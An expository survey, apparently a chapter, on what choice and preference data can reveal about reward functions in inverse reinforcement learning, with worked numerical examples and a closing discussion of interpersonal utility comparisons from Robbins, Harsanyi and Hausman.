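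A small change in the office worker's situation can determine whether her log-policy rewards predict her choices correctly. When the building closed at 17:15, they wrongly predicted that she would still stay at 17:00 on 71 per cent of days. If instead the building stays open but the computers shut down, so that she can only leave at 17:15, the same rewards correctly predict 27 per cent. The reward at 17:00 includes the appeal of the report. When the computers shut down, she still reaches the state at 17:15, where the reward of −2.13 for leaving cancels that appeal. Nothing cancels it when the building closes, because she never reaches that state.

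A further ambiguity arises when a reward can depend on an action's result as well as the action, and the result is uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that behaviour then reveals at most the average reward over the possible results. Suppose a train is late one time in ten. A reward of 1 for taking it, whether or not it is late, has the same average as a reward of 2 when it is on time and −8 when it is late. If the train becomes late half the time, the first average stays at 1 but the second falls to −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever these probabilities change, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new environment.

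### Anchors

Econometricians usually solve this by fixing in advance the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. This supplies exactly the n numbers that the policy doesn't determine. In the example, suppose the researcher assumes that going home has a reward of 0 from either place and that the park has a reward of 1. The Q of the park is then 1. The choice probabilities imply that the Q of work is 1 higher, so work must have a reward of 2.

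*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) uses an anchor to extend AIRL to rewards that depend on actions. It studies serial fiction, where a reader decides after each episode whether to stop or to continue by paying or waiting. As Rawat and Rust describe the method, stopping has a reward of 0 and leads to a final state where h is also 0, so the score for stopping is −h(s). This score must equal the log-probability of stopping, so h(s) = −log π(stop|s). Substituting this value of h gives the reward for continuing.

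For example, suppose that 20 per cent of readers stop at one episode and 10 per cent at the next, with γ = 0.9. Then h is 1.61 at the first episode and 2.30 at the next, and the reward for reading on is log 0.8 − 0.9 × 2.30 + 1.61, or −0.69. Four in five readers continue despite this negative reward because they expect to enjoy later episodes. The log-policy reward for the same step is −0.22, which combines the step's own reward with that expectation.

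Using this anchor means assuming that stopping is worth the same after every episode. If stopping at a cliff-hanger is more frustrating than stopping after a resolved plot, the episodes' estimated rewards will include that difference. Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted a treatment group's behavior in a field experiment. That is better evidence than a good fit to past choices, but it supports the anchor only if the experiment changed where actions lead. If the experiment only raised or lowered rewards by known amounts, a model with the wrong anchor would have predicted the result equally well.

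The Saturday example shows how a wrong anchor can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose that leaving work is a relief worth 1, and that work has a reward of only 1. The woman still works with probability 0.731, so a researcher who sets the reward for going home to 0 fits her choices perfectly and concludes that work has a reward of 2. He also correctly predicts her response to the free lunch. But when the buses stop, he predicts that she will work on 73 per cent of Saturdays, and she actually works on 50 per cent.

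Many situations have no natural "do nothing" action, or have one that people almost never take. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore replaces the anchor action with an *anchor policy*. The researcher chooses a probability for each action in each state and fixes the average reward under those probabilities. A common choice gives every action equal weight and sets the average to zero. In the example, this makes the reward 0.5 for work and −0.5 for the park. The park's reward is negative because the two rewards must average zero, so it doesn't mean she dislikes the park.

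The method estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier, then solves a linear equation for the one potential that gives the required average reward in each state. These averages can be set by convention or estimated from data. In medicine, for example, separate records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply them, but the measured outcome must be what the doctors were trying to achieve.

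In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use an anchor policy to transfer rewards from one environment to another with different dynamics or discounting. Their method jointly estimates the reward in the old environment and the best policy in the new one, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the first estimate. They tested it in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The guarantees concern the reward function that the anchor selects, so they do not protect against errors caused by a wrong anchor.

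### Watching behaviour in more than one environment

Data from a second environment can replace an anchor. Cao and colleagues consider two softmax agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or dynamics. If the environments differ enough, only one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant added to every reward. The environments differ enough exactly when no shaping in one has the same effect on the rewards as shaping in the other, unless at least one of the two potentials is constant.

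In the Saturday example, a second woman might have the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original rewards, she also works with probability 0.731. Under the shaped rewards, the Q of work is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and the Q of the park is 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so she works with probability 0.076. Her choices would therefore rule out at least one of the two reward functions. They would not determine the rewards uniquely, because raising both morning rewards by one amount and lowering the rewards for both journeys home by another can leave both women's choices unchanged.

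With the second environment, the model can also fail to fit. Some reward function always fits a single policy, but there may be none that fits two. If there is none, the agents have different rewards or do not choose as the model assumes.

The theorem assumes that both agents have the same rewards and noise scale, and that the researcher knows each discount factor. Identical rewards are a strong assumption for two people, but a more plausible one for the same person before and after a change, such as a new bus timetable, if she understands the change and it has not altered what she wants. In practice, the environments must also differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards.

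A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. At the last step before it, the only future value is that of the ending, which the researcher knows, so choices there reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier choices also reflect future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that if the rewards stay the same throughout, comparing last-step choices with earlier ones can identify the rewards up to a constant, provided that the agent can reach every state and her actions differ enough in where they lead.

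Shehab and colleagues relax the assumption that rewards are constant. Their algorithm finds the reward function that changes the fewest times while still explaining the policy. This yields simpler explanations but doesn't show that a person's rewards rarely change.

### When AIRL recovers the reward

AIRL's guarantee requires different restrictions. According to Rawat and Rust, each action must have one certain result, the true reward must depend only on the state, and the network g must receive only the state as input. Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value plus a constant.

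When the next state is random, the intended split of f is generally incompatible with a perfect discriminator. At the ideal optimum, f equals log π(a|s), which does not depend on the next state s′. But f contains γh(s′), which varies with s′ if h is the true value function, and g cannot cancel this variation because it does not depend on s′.

Making g depend only on the state removes the freedom that potential shaping relies on. If two actions lead from one state to different places, g is the same for both, so the difference between their log-probabilities must come from h. This fixes the differences in h between places reachable from the same state.

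These differences determine the whole reward function only if they link all the states together. Cao and colleagues found that Fu, Luo and Levine had stated this part of the guarantee too imprecisely, and that it was false on some readings. Cao and colleagues corrected it by defining two states as linked if an agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and requiring a chain of such links between any two states.

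The Saturday example fails this test even if the rewards belong to places instead of actions. The morning always leads to work or the park, and neither can be reached any other way. So adding any number to the reward for the morning and subtracting it from the rewards for work and the park leaves her choices unchanged. Her choices do determine the difference between the rewards for work and the park.

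The method can work well when the conditions hold at least roughly. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs after training. A policy learned by pure imitation failed completely, while the reward from AIRL let the ant learn a new way to crawl.

Human choices often violate the condition that reward depends only on the state. If a commuter can reach the office by bus or on foot, and the state records only where she is, a state-only reward function must assign the same reward to the ride and the walk. Rawat and Rust consider the condition rarely satisfied in economics. Cao and colleagues show that many policies have no state-only reward function that explains them, so the data can sometimes refute the condition.

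### What other kinds of data determine

Researchers can also ask people which of two sequences they prefer. Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited data of each kind. The table gives their main findings for steps that can occur, leaving out the ambiguity about random results.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect maximiser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
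| Choices of a softmax agent | Potential shaping |
| Exact returns of whole sequences | Shaping with a potential of zero at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | Shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole sequences | The same shaping, and the unit of reward |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of sequences | Nothing |

Asking the woman to compare whole Saturdays would not distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones, because both give the same return for each kind of day. Even if we knew those returns exactly, we could not work out the reward for each step.

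Asking her to compare parts of a day would distinguish the two reward functions. If she were asked to choose between the journey home from work and the journey home from the park, she should pick each half the time if the original rewards are right, but the journey from work 99.9 per cent of the time if the shaped rewards are right. This test works only if she judges each journey by what happens during it, and not by whether it means she spent the day at the park.

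The result for fragments also depends on the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer follows a softmax rule with a known noise scale, so the frequency of each answer shows how much the fragments differ in reward. Error-free answers would determine less about the reward function, because they would show only which fragment is better.

Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguity within a single environment, and they suggest that researchers may gain more from collecting data in several environments.

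## Comparing steps and whole action sequences

Choice data can be enough to compare two actions, or two days of actions, even if they don't determine the rewards. They are enough if every reward function that fits the choices gives the same result. For a softmax agent in a known environment, these functions differ only by potential shaping, so we can test a comparison by adding an arbitrary potential and checking whether the result changes.

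### Comparing steps

Shaping lowers the Q of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cannot change which action has the highest Q in that state, or by how much. It can change almost any other comparison between steps. The table uses the three reward functions from the Saturday example, with γ = σ = 1.

| Difference | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Log-policy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
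| Q of work minus Q of the park | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for work minus reward for the park | 1 | −6 | 1 |
| Reward for work minus reward for going home from work | 2 | −4 | −0.31 |
| Return of a work day minus return of a park day | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows that even the rewards for two actions in the same state can change order. They keep their difference only if both actions lead to the same next state, because shaping then changes both rewards equally. If a commuter reaches the office at the same time by bus or on foot, her choices determine how much more rewarding the ride is than the walk.

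Rewards in different states generally can't be compared as reliably. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) extract scores from models that imitate demonstrations of robot tasks. They prove that these scores rank the actions within a state exactly, but that the difference between scores in two states includes an unknown amount.

A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by always using the log-policy rewards, which the policy determines completely. But comparing them across states only shows how predictable the choices were. The journey home has a log-policy reward of 0, the highest possible, because the woman has no alternative. If she had two equally attractive ways to spend an hour, each would have a log-policy reward of −0.7. If she had ten, each would have −2.3, however much she enjoyed them.

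### Comparing whole sequences

Most of the shaping cancels when we add up the rewards along a sequence. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᵀ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the process has ended, the potential of the last state is zero. The returns of two sequences with the same first state then change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. This also holds for unfinished sequences that reach the same state after the same number of steps.

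In the Saturday example, a day at work has a return of 2 + 0 = 2 under the original rewards and −1 + 3 = 2 under the shaped ones. A day in the park has a return of 1 + 0 = 1 under the original rewards and 5 − 4 = 1 under the shaped ones. The log-policy rewards give returns of −0.31 for work and −1.31 for the park. Both are lower by 2.31 because the potential in the morning is 2.31 instead of 0, so the difference between them is still 1.

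This difference is in units of the noise scale. A difference of 1 means that she has the better kind of day about 2.7 (*e*) times as often as the other kind.

### Return and probability

The same cancellation connects the return to the probability of a sequence. Where each action has one certain result, the log-policy reward σ log π(a|s) is the original reward shaped with V as the potential, r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying each step by its discount and adding up a complete sequence cancels every value except the first, so

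return = V(start) + σ Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where t counts the steps from zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the undiscounted version for problems with a fixed number of steps.

On Saturday morning, V is log(e² + e) = 2.313. The log-probability of choosing work is −0.313, and going home adds nothing because its probability is 1. The return of a day at work is therefore 2.313 − 0.313 = 2. For the park, it is 2.313 − 1.313 = 1.

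When γ is 1, the sum of the log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Ranking an agent's sequences by return is then the same as ranking them by their probability under the model, given where they start. A higher return for one of her Saturdays than another means only that the model assigns it a higher probability.

Unusual days therefore always rank low. Suppose the woman visits a distant friend one Saturday a year. The model gives this day a probability of about 1 in 52 and a low return, although it may be the best day of her year. The researcher could add to the state whether the friend has invited her. The visit would then be probable on the morning she is invited, but that morning would be a different starting state from all the others, so the probabilities would no longer determine how the visit ranks against her other Saturdays.

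Discounting weakens the link between a sequence's return and its probability, because an improbable choice counts for less the later it comes. Suppose she goes to the park on 40 per cent of Saturdays and always goes straight home from there. On the other 60 per cent she works, and then leaves on time or late with equal probability. A park day has a probability of 0.40, and a work day that ends on time has a probability of 0.30. With γ = 0.5, the discounted log-probabilities add up to −0.92 for the park day and −0.86 for the work day that ends on time, so the work day has the higher return even though it is less probable.

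### Where comparisons of sequences fail

Suppose the woman can only stay at home on Sundays, which has a reward of 0. Under the original rewards, a Saturday at work has a return of 2 and a Sunday 0. Under the log-policy rewards, the Saturday has a return of −0.31 and the Sunday still 0, so the order reverses. She can never choose between a Saturday and a Sunday, so her choices contain no evidence about which is better.

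Stopping the record early causes a similar problem. If it ends when she reaches work or the park, work totals 1 more than the park under the original rewards, but the park totals 6 more than work under the shaped rewards. The results differ because the two sequences end in different places.

The returns of sequences with different lengths can still be compared correctly, as long as both sequences really end. In the office example, staying until closing takes two steps and leaving at once takes one. The log-policy rewards give discounted totals of −0.45 and −1.25, which differ by 0.8, as do the true returns. But adding a constant to every reward, for instance to make the rewards average zero, changes the longer sequence's return by more.

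The discount factor used to add up the rewards must also match the one used to infer them. In the office example, γ is 0.9. Suppose the rewards are shaped with a potential of 20 at 17:15 and 0 at 17:00. Staying at 17:00 then has a reward of 17, and staying at 17:15 has a reward of −18. The discounted return is still 0.8, but the plain sum changes from 1 to −1. Leaving at once has a total of 0 either way, so by the plain sum, staying is better than leaving under the original rewards but worse under the shaped ones.

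Choices in a single environment can't reveal the right discount factor, because Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy and any γ below 1, some reward function would produce that policy. If AIRL's training has fully succeeded, adding up its full score without discounting always gives the log-probability of the agent's actions. When γ is below 1, this total ranks action sequences by return only by coincidence.

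If actions have random results, luck also affects the return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the identity then needs an extra term for each step, equal to the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states the agent might have reached. Suppose a woman waits for a bus that comes half the time. She gets a reward of 3 if it comes and she rides home, and −1 if it doesn't and she has to walk. Her value while waiting is 1, so the luck term is 2 when the bus comes and −2 when it doesn't. Because she never has a choice, the log-probabilities of her actions add up to 0 in both cases, so you can't tell from them which day went better.

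The identity also doesn't help if the state leaves out something the variety lover cares about. The model that ignores her first lunch gives soup twice the same probability, and therefore the same return, as soup then salad, which she always prefers. The identity ranks sequences by the model's probabilities, which need not match how often the sequences occur.

### Summed reward or regret

Having people compare fragments of sequences seems to avoid much of this, because such comparisons can determine every reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute this result to the wide range of comparisons they allow, including comparisons between a single step and an empty sequence. They also assume that people judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards.

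Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge fragments by *regret* instead. Regret measures how far the actions in a fragment fall short of the best available ones. Where each action has a certain result and nothing is discounted, it is

regret = V\*(start) − [summed reward + V\*(end)]

Here V\* is the value under the best policy, without softmax noise. If we measure each advantage against the best action, so that the best action has an advantage of zero, regret is also the negative of the sum of the fragment's advantages.

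Two short hypothetical clips show a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

To test this, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate the summed reward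 and the regret of every path.

Each model's score was its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability it assigned to people's answers. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the answers people gave, so regret predicted better, but neither model came close to explaining every answer. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the path that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

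The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when there were few comparisons, and both models led to it when there were many. However, the summed-reward model did so only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than random driving.

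If people judge by regret, their comparisons of fragments cannot remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged. In the earlier test, the woman chooses between the journey home from work and the journey home from the park. Each journey is the only action available, so each has a regret of zero. She would choose each half the time whether the original or the shaped rewards were right. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons identify which policies are optimal, a weaker result than identifying the rewards.

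Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or gamble, with an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who judges outcomes without error will prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whatever the size of the prize. Her answers therefore don't show whether the prize exceeds 10, and the gamble is worth taking only if it does.

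People's judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, repeated the delivery task with different instructions and displays. Showing people each path's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the measure shown, in groups of 39 to 43 people. Teaching people to calculate one of the two measures had a similar effect, in groups of ten.

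The wording of the question had a smaller effect. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" significantly moved answers towards summed reward. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. People's answers may also have been close to regret already. In a related experiment, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward.

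The regret model also assumes that people understand all the transition dynamics. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from comparisons of fragments, avoids the regret model partly for this reason. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which the assumption fails. Someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that it can leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one, so she prefers paths towards that wall. An algorithm that assumes regret and knows the real layout will infer that she values the wall itself.

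Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling her choices as depending on the summed reward of a fragment plus the future reward she expects from its last state, whether or not that expectation is correct. The algorithm learns her rewards and her expectations as separate functions. In a test with two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls, the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short fragments to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both fragments ended in the same state, where the expected future rewards cancel. The simulated people followed the assumed choice rule exactly, so the result doesn't show that real people choose this way.

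### Advantages mistaken for rewards

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes they judge by summed reward learns an approximation of each action's advantage and uses it as if it were the reward.

This causes few problems when controlling a robot. With exact advantages as rewards, the best action in every state has a reward of zero and every other action has a negative reward. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward therefore behaves optimally. Simulated agents learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, because they did not have to work out the long-term consequences of their actions.

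Errors in the learned advantages cause this problem. Comparing fragments of equal length doesn't reveal a constant added to every step, so the best action may end up with a reward above or below zero. If an agent can then earn a positive total by repeating a loop, it will do so forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when it should keep going.

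Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. In 75 runs, treating the learned advantages as rewards gave different results from choosing the action with the highest advantage. The explanation correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those runs. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the best actions' rewards closer to zero but did not remove the error.

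Mistaking value for reward can be much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who compare single steps from the same state by the immediate reward and the value of where each step leads. It proves that, with enough data linking all the states, an algorithm that assumes people compare by summed reward learns the value function plus a constant as the reward.

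In their example, an agent can reach a large reward only by passing through an unpleasant state that gives a reward of −1 per step, and after collecting the large reward it must wait a long time before trying again. If the learned reward for the unpleasant state is even a twentieth of the large reward, the agent may maximise its learned reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Exact advantages would not cause this, because they subtract the current state's value from the next state's value, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a valuable state.

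Advantages are still a poor measure of how good a day was. A man in hospital with a broken leg has a total advantage of zero for the day if he makes the best available choice at every step. If he later spends a day on a beach and picks the slightly worse of two restaurants, his total for that day is negative.

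## Comparing inferred rewards between individuals

Suppose one network gives Ana's Tuesday a total reward of 12 and Ben's a total of 9. To conclude that Ana's preferences were better satisfied than Ben's, a researcher might reason as follows:

1. The same network scored both days.
2. The two totals are therefore on the same numerical scale.
3. A shared numerical scale is a shared scale of preference.
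4. The person with the higher total is therefore better satisfied.

Using one network to score both days is very little evidence that Ana's and Ben's totals share a scale of preference. A spreadsheet can sort a column that lists Ana's height in inches and Ben's in centimetres, but the order doesn't show who is taller. For the totals to share a scale, training would have to rule out networks that measure Ana and Ben in different units or from different zeros. Training only compares the model's predictions with recorded choices, so it can't rule out a difference of scale that leaves every prediction the same.

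### Personal offsets

Many models take a person's traits, such as age and occupation, as inputs. Write these traits as x and add an amount c(x), the person's *offset*, to every reward:

r′(s,a,x) = r(s,a,x) + c(x)

Suppose every day has 96 steps and rewards are not discounted. Adding a constant c to Ben's reward at each step raises the total for every day he could choose by 96 × c, so his choices don't change. If c is 0.05, his total for Tuesday rises by 4.8, from 9 to 13.8, while Ana's stays at 12.

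The same thing can happen in adversarial IRL. If the reward term g contains Ben's offset, the shaping term h can cancel it by adding c times the number of steps left in the day. The discriminator performs equally well with or without the offset, so the offset's size depends on arbitrary details of training.

Summing the full score f instead of g removes this freedom, but that total is only the log-probability of the person's actions. A man whose actions each have probability 0.99 under the model gets a total of −0.96, while a woman whose actions each have probability 0.95 gets −4.92, even if she loves her varied days and his routine bores him.

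A person's traits are part of the state, so Ana's morning and Ben's are different starting states. Nobody chooses between being Ana and being Ben, so we cannot use choices to rank Ana's day against Ben's. We could not rank a Saturday against a Sunday for the same reason, since the woman in that example never chose between them.

Leaving traits out of the model removes the offsets, but it requires assuming that everyone has the same reward function. Suppose 70 per cent of people spend Tuesday evening at home and 30 per cent go to a dance class. With σ = 1, the model gives the evening at home a value 0.85 higher than the class. Every dancer therefore scores lower than everyone who stayed in, even one who has looked forward to the class all week, because her total reflects how popular her choices are. Adding age and occupation only narrows the assumption, since two 40-year-old nurses must still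 share a reward function.

### More random or less interested

Softmax probabilities depend only on rewards divided by the noise scale, σ. If going out has a reward of 2, staying in has a reward of 1 and σ is 1, a person goes out 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of 4 and 2 with σ = 2 give the same probability. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish one person from another who cares twice as much and has twice the noise.

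Researchers usually set σ to 1 for everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical rewards and days, but Ben's choices are twice as noisy, perhaps because he sleeps badly or has reasons that the survey doesn't record. The model will estimate his rewards at half their true values. If the true total for the day is 6, Ana scores 6 and Ben scores 3. If we first subtract 0.125 from every reward, which changes no choice, the true total becomes −6. Ana then scores −6 and Ben −3, so Ben appears better off.

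Tran and colleagues warn that people may differ in their rewards, beliefs, constraints or noise scales, and that a neural network's representation of a person is harder to interpret when it combines all these differences. A network with a fixed noise scale σ can only represent a difference in noise as a difference in reward.

This problem is well known in research on consumer and travel choices. If an extra euro lowers the estimated utility of a product by 1 in one group of shoppers and by 0.5 in another, the second group may care less about price, or its choices may be noisier. In the 1990s, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test to run before comparing such groups. The researcher multiplies all of one group's estimates by the single factor that brings them closest to the other's, then tests whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. Noise can explain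 the whole difference if the weights on price, quality and brand are all half as large, but if only the weight on price is smaller, the groups' relative tastes differ.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes comes from all of a person's weights being scaled up or down together. It develops a model that allows for both this scaling and differences in relative taste. Even then, the common factor is ambiguous, because a person who cares twice as much about everything produces the same pattern of choices as a person who is half as noisy. These methods can therefore show that two people want different things, but not that one of them wants things more.

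### Robbins and Harsanyi

Economists debated whether utility can be compared between people long before anyone trained a neural network on choices. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that we could never discover the difference if it were more sensitive to every pleasure and pain in the same ratio. In the softmax model, this means multiplying both a person's rewards and their noise scale by a thousand.

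Lionel Robbins made the point influential in 1932. He reasoned that people can observe their own minds but not anyone else's, and concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." His position was milder than its reputation. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender (Robbins, 1997). Mises Wire, an outlet sympathetic to economists who reject such comparisons altogether, acknowledges that he did not call them meaningless in that comment.

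John Harsanyi thought the sceptics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utilities between people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) begins with a man who wants to give a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He must compare *differences* in utility, meaning how much each friend would gain, rather than *levels*, meaning how well off each friend is. Utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of utilities, needs only comparisons of differences, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person needs comparisons of levels.

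Different offsets in two people's inferred rewards make their reward levels incomparable, but don't affect the differences between each person's rewards. Unequal noise scales distort both levels and differences. The claim that Ana is better satisfied than Ben is about levels, so it needs more support than the claim that she would gain more than him from the concert, which is only about differences.

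Harsanyi answers the sceptics with a principle of scientific method, that we shouldn't assume a hidden difference in satisfaction between two people who have similar preferences and react similarly in every way we can observe. For people who differ, he argues that their tastes have causes, such as genes, education and experience. If R lists all these causes for a person and A is that person's situation, then one function V(A,R) gives everyone's utility. Harsanyi admits that we know V very imperfectly, and that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some esoteric art form really enjoy it or deceive themselves. But he argues that a comparison can still be meaningful even if it is mistaken.

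Harsanyi meant V to represent the psychological laws that determine utility. A network that takes traits as inputs resembles V in that it applies one function to everyone and explains their differences by their characteristics, but because it is trained on choices, it learns how traits affect choices. Its rewards would fit those choices equally well if c(x) were added to them or if they were rescaled together with the noise.

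Hausman (1995) makes a similar objection to V itself in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. We have rough laws about which circumstances lead people to acquire which preferences. But to compare people, we would need laws that relate each person's preferences and the state of the world to some impersonal measure of satisfaction, and he sees no evidence to base them on.

Choices between options or between lotteries do not connect one person's utility scale to another's. List considers whether far richer evidence would help, such as facial expressions, heartbeat, neural activity and how quickly people choose. Suppose Ana's and Ben's readings are the same. We could still multiply Ben's utility by 10 if we also assumed that each unit of it has a tenth of the effect on his readings. To rule this out, we must assume that utility shows itself in the same way in everyone.

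Harsanyi's principle supports that assumption as good method, but a sceptic can reject it, and List fully agrees with neither side. He compares the problem to translation where, according to the philosopher W. V. Quine, rival translations can fit everything a speaker says and does, yet translators still choose one for good reasons. List thinks that evidence alone does not determine interpersonal comparisons, but that we can make them without being arbitrary if we state the extra assumption.

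### Hausman's zero-one rule

Hausman mainly criticizes the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. On this theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as she prefers, whatever she feels about it. He argues that taking the theory literally requires comparing people in a way that nobody would accept.

If utility only represents a ranking, being well satisfied can only mean being high in one's own ranking. We can then compare people's satisfaction only at the very top and bottom of their rankings. Counting the options below Ana's current situation doesn't help, because how we divide the world into options is arbitrary, and once we include lotteries, there are infinitely many options above and below.

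An interval scale allows more, provided that it has a highest and a lowest point. Hausman argues that the only correct method is then the *zero-one rule*, which gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then compares where people are in between. He bases the rule on what preference satisfaction is, not on fairness. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, none of their preferences is satisfied to any degree, so neither has more preference satisfaction than the other. On his view, anyone who says that Ben's worst is worse than Ana's must be thinking of something else, such as pain.

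The zero-one rule has strange results. Someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss has a higher top to her scale, so the same pleasant life leaves her further from the top than it would leave someone else. Hausman concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only possible comparison. She also argues that his requirement that a theory of welfare permit ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories too.

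Hausman assigns 0 and 1 to the worst and best of everything a person has conceived of, but a researcher who rescales each person's inferred rewards to run from 0 to 1 uses only the options in the data. Hausman's argument therefore doesn't support this rescaling. If Ben's options are all dreary and Ana's are all delightful, the rescaling still gives each person's best day a value of 1.

### Repairs that disagree

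Researchers can put people on one scale by choosing something to treat as equal between them. The table sets out four common approaches.

| Method | What it treats as equal | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one range | The gap between each person's worst and best options | Levels and differences |
| Equal variance | The typical spread of each person's utilities | Differences, and levels if it also sets the averages equal |
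| Common money unit | The value of an extra euro | Differences |
| Ratios, such as the value of time | Nothing | How people trade one thing for another |

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons that researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting and the division of goods, give for rescaling utilities. Rescaling gives each person an equal say, much like one vote each. It also stops people from winning everything by reporting enormous utilities, and it lets researchers prove performance guarantees that they couldn't prove if utilities had no limit. These are good reasons to rescale utilities when designing a voting rule, but they are not evidence that two people's best and worst outcomes matter to them equally.

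Setting σ to 1 for everyone is also a repair, though researchers seldom present it as one. It resembles the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of measuring happiness in the smallest increments a person can perceive, which Ng defends in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. But σ measures how reliably a difference affects someone's choices as the researcher sees them. If Ben's choices look noisy because the survey left out his reasons, his σ doesn't measure how finely he perceives his own happiness.

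Ratios of weights avoid both confounds. Suppose each minute of travel lowers Ana's estimated utility by 0.1 and each euro of cost lowers it by 0.5. She would pay €0.20 to save a minute, or €12 an hour. Ben's estimates are 0.05 and 0.125, so he would pay €24 an hour, even though his weight on time is only half of Ana's. The noise scale divides both weights, so it cancels in the ratio, and an offset affects neither weight. Tran and colleagues add that the ratio is a value of time only if omitted factors don't bias the estimates of the two weights. If faster trains are also more comfortable and the model leaves out comfort, part of what Ben seems to pay for time is actually for comfort.

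Now suppose a new line would shorten both commutes by 30 minutes, and we want to know who would gain more. Estimated utility would rise by 3 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. We also need the utilities of their possible days. Suppose Ana's six possible kinds of day have utilities of 0, 0, 0, 12, 12 and 12, and Ben's six have utilities of 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 8. Ana's utilities then have a range of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, while Ben's have a range of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.3.

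| Measure of the gain | Ana | Ben | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own range | 0.25 | 0.19 | Ana |
| Own standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.65 | Ben |
| Euros | 6 | 12 | Ben |

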